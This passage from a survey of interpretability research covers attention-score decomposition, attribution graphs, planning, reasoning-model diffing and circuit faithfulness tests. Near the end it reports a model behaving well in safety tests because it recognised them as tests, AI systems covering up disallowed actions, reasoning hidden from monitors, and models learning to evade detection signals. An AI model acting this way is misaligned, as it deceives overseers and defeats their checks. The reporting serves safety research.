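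Other models write one digit at a time, starting from the left, so they have to anticipate carries from columns they have not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential",

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \cdots,$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total of the one after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1.

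If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. They did, with a fitted noise level of about 0.05. At that level, the formula predicts a wrong carry about 34% of the time when $\Phi$ is 1.02, but only 2% when it is 1.10. Wen and colleagues also rebuilt each digit with 86.7% accuracy from two simple classifiers trained on the last layer, one for the column total and one for the carry. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main weakness. These experiments show what information the last layer contains, but they don't trace the circuit that computes it.

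The same account does not explain multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right of the answer usually had the correct parity (odd or even), while wrong digits further left were more often off by one, as they would be after a missed carry. The models therefore seem to track a digit's parity more reliably than its value.

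Transformers can learn to represent carries explicitly if the training task encourages it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model encoded the incoming carry at the space and used that position to predict the next digit. The paper argues that this is compatible with the heuristics in large models, whose training data never required a systematic carry.

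Large models also sometimes fail a multiplication in one format and solve it in another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* studied such cases in Llama-3-8B by copying the activations of shared neurons from a successful run on code or a word problem into the failed run on the plain expression. This corrected 80% to 85% of the multiplication failures and more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures. But many of these neurons are in layers where the successful run already encodes the answer, so the transfer may have copied the answer without repairing the step that went wrong.

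## Tracing why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. They also add up the contributions of all the attention heads involved, so they don't show which heads carried the information. Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs essentially useless for the many prompts where most of the computation is choosing where to attend.

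One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the "Sally" logit. This shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the name had occurred earlier. Analysis of the weights of two-layer models had already produced a better explanation, in which an induction head finds the token that followed the previous "Aunt".

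The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is what a reader would want to know.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by breaking down the attention score, the number a head computes for a pair of positions before the softmax. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and at the position it might attend to (the key side). A sparse autoencoder can split both streams into features. Let $f_i$ be the activations on the query side, $g_j$ those on the key side, and $v_i$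 and $v_j$ the features' directions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

$$x_{\text{query}}^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_{\text{key}} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, v_j\right) + R,$$

where $R$ collects the terms that involve the autoencoder's constant or its errors. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* had already used this kind of split in 2024, on a model trained on the board game Othello. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it without a prompt, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does.

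Suppose the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", so that the next token should be "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two kinds of pairs that direct attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The table illustrates them with invented numbers. Activations are in brackets, and the last factor in each product is the fixed weight:

| Query side, at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
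|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.0 |

The total is 4.9, and almost all of it comes from two pairs that contribute independently. In the real case, several other kinds of pairs also contributed. One kind combined the constant on the query side with features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

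With 100 features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, and with 200 there are 40,000. Each head has a separate list of this length for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead looks for low-dimensional signals that pass between tokens through a head.

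A large score does not guarantee much attention, because attention depends on how a position's score compares with the others. If "Sue" scores 4.9 and another token scores 2.9, "Sue" gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention. If the other token's score rises to 4.9, the two get equal attention, although nothing in the table has changed. A full explanation must therefore also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. The method provides the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but researchers have to find the important negative ones by hand.

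The recovered features may also miss part of the attention score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures this by splitting the query into a part for an item's order, a part for its wording and a remainder. In its worked example, the remainder accounts for some of the score.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To explain an edge in a graph, a researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried it. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge between features several layers apart can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route across five layers can use one head or none in each layer, so there are $13^5$, or 371,293, possible routes.

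Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge is then the sum of a part that went through attention, a part that went through the MLP and a part that the residual stream carried unchanged. Head $h$ contributes

$$f_s\, f_t \left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{ts}$$

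to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the share of attention that the target's position gives to the source's position. They call this contribution the head loading. It identifies the heads whose attention scores are worth splitting.

This change makes edges through the MLPs, which were linear with transcoders, nonlinear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues also tried two alternatives that replace or decompose attention outputs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

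### What the pairs revealed

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" combine two searches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by carrying the title forward from the previous token. In these heads, features for first names at "Sally" interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the token before it. This resembles the two-step mechanism in small models, but the searches are broader than a match between identical tokens. The analysis omits the effect of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

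To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. Without the freezing, later heads probably compensate for the change, as in the self-repair seen in GPT-2 small.

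On the World War II question, "correct answer" features are active on the 1945 option. They interact with features at the end of the prompt which indicate that the model has to choose an option, and with the constant on the query side. The heads therefore generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly in multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues checked the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

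This leaves open how the model marks 1945 as correct. The improved graph suggests that the model does so by combining features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, but this explanation is incomplete because error nodes hide the information arriving from other tokens.

Yes-or-no questions provided the clearest case of information missing from a frozen-attention graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", and the differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers.

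The answer depends on which heads carry the input. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and write features for plausible properties. "Discordance" heads do so when the two conflict, and write features for discordant statements. Banana and yellow features together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while banana and red features do the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues replaced yellow with red on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

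The same heads also seem to check sums. On "18+5=23?", features at "23" that represent numbers separated by intervals of 5 interact with the "5" earlier in the question. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear sign that the model first calculated 23. If this is right, the addition circuit that produces an answer to 36 + 59 may not be the one the model uses to check a given answer. They call the conclusion preliminary and do not know how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

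### Why stating a harmful purpose changes the answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, then used the method to study a behaviour across 129 multiple-choice questions they wrote, each with two options. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The statement therefore did not make the model reliably choose the wrong option.

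Goel and colleagues first checked whether the model still recognised the right answer. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, though it was less active overall than without the harmful statement. The heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option, so Goel and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the heads still selected it and a later component reversed the choice.

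Splitting the attention scores pointed to a query-side feature labelled "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with key-side features that detect harm, which lowers the attention score, and barely interacts with the "correct answer" features. In one of the heads that select answers, the negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The usual pull towards the correct answer was still there, but the negative interaction competed with it, so the two options received similar attention.

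Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention, because a query-side change alters only where a head attends. With attention frozen, the same intervention would have had no effect. A frozen-attention graph could have shown which letter reached the output, but it has no edge for a feature that only directs attention away from the other letter.

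The evidence for the harm-detection features is weaker. If the account is right, suppressing one of them on the correct option should restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required intervening earlier and in more layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features across many layers may detect harm together. They also found that the unexplained error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not worked out.

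The base model, which lacks the later training that makes it an assistant, was unaffected by the harmful statements and got every question right. Goel and colleagues do not know whether that later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. They found a similar negative interaction between "refuse and redirect" and a feature for users listing medical symptoms, which suggests the mechanism is not specific to multiple-choice questions.

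### Behaviour spread over many heads

Splitting attention scores one head at a time can mislead if several heads share a job and each also has other jobs. This arrangement is called attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition in neurons. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to test for it in an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature moves information between positions using a learned mixture of the model's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. The restricted features also more often connected tokens with no apparent relation.

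The sharing seems to extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10, and it needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers. Methods that decompose one layer at a time may therefore split a single behaviour into several.

Multi-token transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, so they don't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn query and key features in matched pairs, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. This would keep the number of pairs from growing quadratically with the number of features. But pairs of single directions could not closely reproduce the patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match to the patterns,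 and adding more features did not help.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer with a sparse one called Lorsa. It has thousands of small heads, each writing along a single direction, and only a few are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 ordinary heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active. About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads. In Pythia-160M, for example, two ordinary heads contribute almost equally to an induction behaviour specific to the word "you".

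When Llama-3.1-8B completes "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Overlapping rules like these, which other researchers found in MLP neurons, therefore also appear in how attention moves the numbers.

Lorsa is better at separating what heads move than why they attend. Giving each head its own small QK part hurt performance, so He and colleagues had heads share QK parts in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. All the heads in a group therefore have the same attention pattern, even if they move different information. Most Lorsa heads were inactive. Early attempts also failed to find pairs of heads that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do. Lorsa's errors resembled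 those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may miss some of the same computation.

Query-key transcoders, proposed in 2024, focus on the attention pattern. They learn separate features for queries and keys, and reproduced the patterns accurately with fewer features than the best ordinary sparse autoencoders for the same layers. The number of possible query-key feature pairs is still quadratic, so a second step learns a mask that keeps only a sparse set of them.

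Some of these methods are now available on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the site could draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder features and Lorsa heads as nodes. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention scores.

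Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the total attribution. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may distribute the same computation differently.

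## What attribution graphs have found in larger models, and what they cost

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they miss some mechanisms completely, but they can still trace others. Lindsey and colleagues used them to investigate ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including recalling two facts in succession and writing rhymes. They then intervened on the original model to check what they had inferred from the graphs. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

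### Recalling two facts in a row

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a multi-step chain and a shortcut that operates alongside it. In the chain, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin".

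Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, barely affected "say a capital", and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that were not capitals. These results fit the graph, but they don't show that the Texas step is necessary, because suppressing "Dallas" could also disrupt the shortcut.

To test the intermediate step directly, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from whichever state is represented at this step.

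Swapping in other places also worked, but places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the features for those places fit less naturally into this circuit. The experiment doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph linked "rabbit" to features that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write most of the line before choosing a last word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

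The features at "it" activate features for the sound to rhyme with. These sound features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and the candidate-word features later promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature found in another poem. They did this at different tokens and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. Such interventions also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line suited its new ending. This matters because a model might represent a likely future word without using it to choose the words before it.

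Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the cross-layer transcoder sometimes fails to capture the planned word.

### Declining to answer, and the share of successes

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, which help determine whether the model answers a question about a person. Lindsey and colleagues see signs in such circuits of a primitive "metacognition" that lets the model track the limits of its knowledge. But a circuit like this could fail when a person is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features and the model doesn't know the fact in question.

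These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. They believe that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme or recall an intermediate fact, but not how often it does either.

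### Replication in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have had to repeat the work on open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce the results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The open-source library Circuit Tracer at first supported Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and later added Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI released a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version to study the greater-than task in GPT-2. By the time of the report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website.

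These efforts reproduced many of the original findings, although the smaller models tended to have less interesting behaviours. The efforts also ran into the same obstacles, including graphs that each covered only one prompt and error nodes that blocked important paths.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* adds that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. They are trained to preserve information, but not how the model arranges it. This could explain why graphs of addition contain lookup features while other methods find numbers arranged on a helix.

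*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used Circuit Tracer to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its definition of planning requires that a representation of a future word cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always repeats the same token is also predictable, even though it does not plan.

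The simplest tasks require the model to choose a small word that depends on a later one:

| Start of the text | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone who handles financial records is" | an | accountant |
| "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is | 1 |
| "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el | pulpo (octopus) |

On the first task, all the models usually chose "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in over 80% of the cases that required it. The models in between improved steadily with size. Smaller models could solve the dog problem but still write "there are 1 dog", so their mistakes are not explained by poor arithmetic.

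In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Removing the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an". On prompts where the models had failed to choose "an", multiplying the planning features' activations by five made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a", which is more common and probably depends less on planning.

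When the experimenters boosted the "accountant" features but froze all the others, the benefit largely disappeared. This suggests that the intermediate features matter and that the "accountant" features don't simply raise the logit for "an" directly. The experiments were less successful on the Spanish task.

Qwen-3 models showed weaker evidence of planning in rhyming couplets than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so not every model that can rhyme plans as Claude does. Given 985 opening lines, the larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme more than half of the time. They often identified the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead, and they did not shape the rest of the line to suit the rhyme. When the experimenters steered the models towards a chosen word in prose, they saw some forward and backward planning, which increased with model size.

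### What training for reasoning changes

Researchers have also used attribution graphs to compare two versions of a model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared base models with versions trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Instead of replacing the MLPs, they kept those of the base model and trained a transcoder $T$ to supply only the difference:

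$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

The difference between the base and reasoning models' MLPs was much easier to reproduce than a whole MLP. The adapters needed 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. In a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's changed its most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%. The method keeps the reasoning model's attention weights, so it does not explain how training changed them.

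Surprisingly, only about 9% of the adapter's features related directly to reasoning, such as those that promote "Wait". Another 37% responded to technical content, and 48% looked like features from any language model. With the full adapter, responses averaged 7,216 tokens and accuracy was 55.2%. Hu and colleagues then removed one class at a time:

| Features removed | Change in length (tokens) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
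|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −4,422 | −2.9 |
| Technical content | −1,186 | −1.7 |
| General language | −2,240 | −2.7 |

The reasoning features account for much more of the response length than the general language features do, but the two groups account for about the same amount of accuracy. Length and accuracy therefore seem to depend partly on different changes.

Attribution graphs traced hesitation words, such as "wait", to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of those in the adapter. The edges run through the base model's own weights, and they indicate that hesitation depends largely on computation the base model already had. Removing these features from the adapter cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses but slightly reduced accuracy. This second test matters more because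 it does not rely on the adapter being a good substitute.

### The labour of reading a graph

Computing a graph is automatic, but labelling and grouping its features by hand takes much longer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full annotation takes one to two hours. At that rate, annotating a thousand graphs would take a researcher roughly a working year.

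They handed the task to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which works in four stages:

1. Describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out irrelevant ones.
3. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50.
4. Merge equivalent groups, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

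This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.

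| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first test favours the automatic method because it groups features by the same kind of description the test uses, while people may also group them by their connections or their role in the prompt. The second test is fairer, and automatic and manual grouping do about equally well on it. Neither test checks whether the groups explain how the model reached its output.

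Another experiment did involve a known mechanism. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method ignores each feature's layer and token position, as well as the edges between features, and addition depends on fine distinctions between similar features.

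Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text. Another model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers examined the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. To meet the definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they would also have to show that the river features caused both "Fork" and the later "River". Researchers can use cheap annotation to find candidates like this one, but they still have to test them.

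### Why two laboratories changed direction

The Google DeepMind interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they were "disappointed" by the progress of such work, including their own. They write that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents that use tools. They also name self-repair, superposition across layers and the persistent errors of learned features as obstacles to near-complete understanding.

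They now choose problems that bear on making artificial general intelligence safe, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on concrete tasks. In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

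This example supports using simple methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. It is weaker evidence about graphs, whose main successes have been in finding mechanisms that nobody had specified in advance. The DeepMind team accepts this distinction. It credits sparse autoencoders with unexpected discoveries, including implicit planning, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several rather than a useless one.

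Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that it may be getting harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so the team has to investigate what caused such behaviour. Both reasons are about urgency, but the DeepMind team also stressed how little the ambitious approach had achieved.

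*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing this work. It compares full understanding to using a debugger on faulty software instead of printing a few values and guessing. A debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once, which would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. The essay also argues that because future systems will differ from current ones, someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

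One reply to the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind and answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the answer make even approximate arguments difficult. Another reply defends the ambitious approach because correcting a model with simpler signals gives it an incentive to hide what those signals detect. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let researchers fix the underlying cause. Cammarata is more hopeful that the goal is attainable, and argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of first extracting features with a second network.

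The two camps also disagree about how to measure progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks, not by how closely it approximates a model's activations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* favours increasingly strict tests of whether explanations and circuits can replace the model's activations without harming its performance. On the strictest tests its author can devise, every existing technique scores zero, so researchers use weaker tests.

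## Do circuits and graphs describe the real computation?

The usual evidence for a circuit is a faithfulness score, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues measured for the recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2 small. This score depends on how the researcher runs the test as well as on the circuit, and other circuits could score equally well. Attribution graphs have a further problem because they describe a replacement model, which may not work the way the original does.

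### How the test affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the recipient-naming circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole attention heads, and had kept each of the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Changing the method had these effects:

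| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower (clearly so only for whole heads) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | much higher |

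The first result casts some doubt on the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit in terms of specific connections between heads, so ablating edges tests their claim more directly. A score well above 100% is also a mismatch.

The order of averaging matters because the percentage becomes enormous on prompts where the model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit did not match the model on many sentences despite a good average.

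Miller and colleagues argue that some of these disagreements are legitimate, because the circuit's task depends on the kind of ablation. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select which name. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also contain the components that make the output a name. This can't explain all of the variation, because averaging in a different order changes the result without changing the task.

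### Models whose circuit is known

Researchers can test a circuit-finding method on a model whose circuit is known by construction. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly which steps the model carries out. One such model computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x".

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. One edge in this model matters only because it carries token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge does not belong in the circuit. Zero ablation replaces the value with zero, which destroys the position information, so under that method the edge is part of the circuit.

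The search algorithm ACDC had recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but had scored poorly when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead. Those scores were low because the reference circuits contained the edges that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the edges that corrupted activations require, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

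Tracr models are much tidier than trained ones, so a method for finding circuits should at least succeed on them. The InterpBench benchmark is meant to be more realistic. It uses small transformers that are trained, rather than compiled, to contain a known circuit.

### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests with fixed passing thresholds. The three strictest are:

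- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score. Anything between 40% and 60% counts as equal.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model on a prompt has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit has more effect than removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

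They applied these tests to six circuits, including the two from Tracr:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient naming | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits did better, but they come from toy transformers. The equivalence test can be too harsh or too lenient, because it counts only which score is higher, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. Passing the first two tests also means only that the data showed no clear difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how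 often their tests miss a real one.

A failed minimality test is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the recipient-naming circuit without making either less faithful. Some of these edges may be unnecessary, while others may be backups that only seem so as long as the main route works.

The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing a random part of the same size from outside the circuit. However, when the removed parts were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The damage from removal alone is therefore a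 poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Several circuits for one network

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking for "either input, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

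They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that got every test input right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each intermediate result. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 matches in total, so the interventions didn't settle which one the network used.

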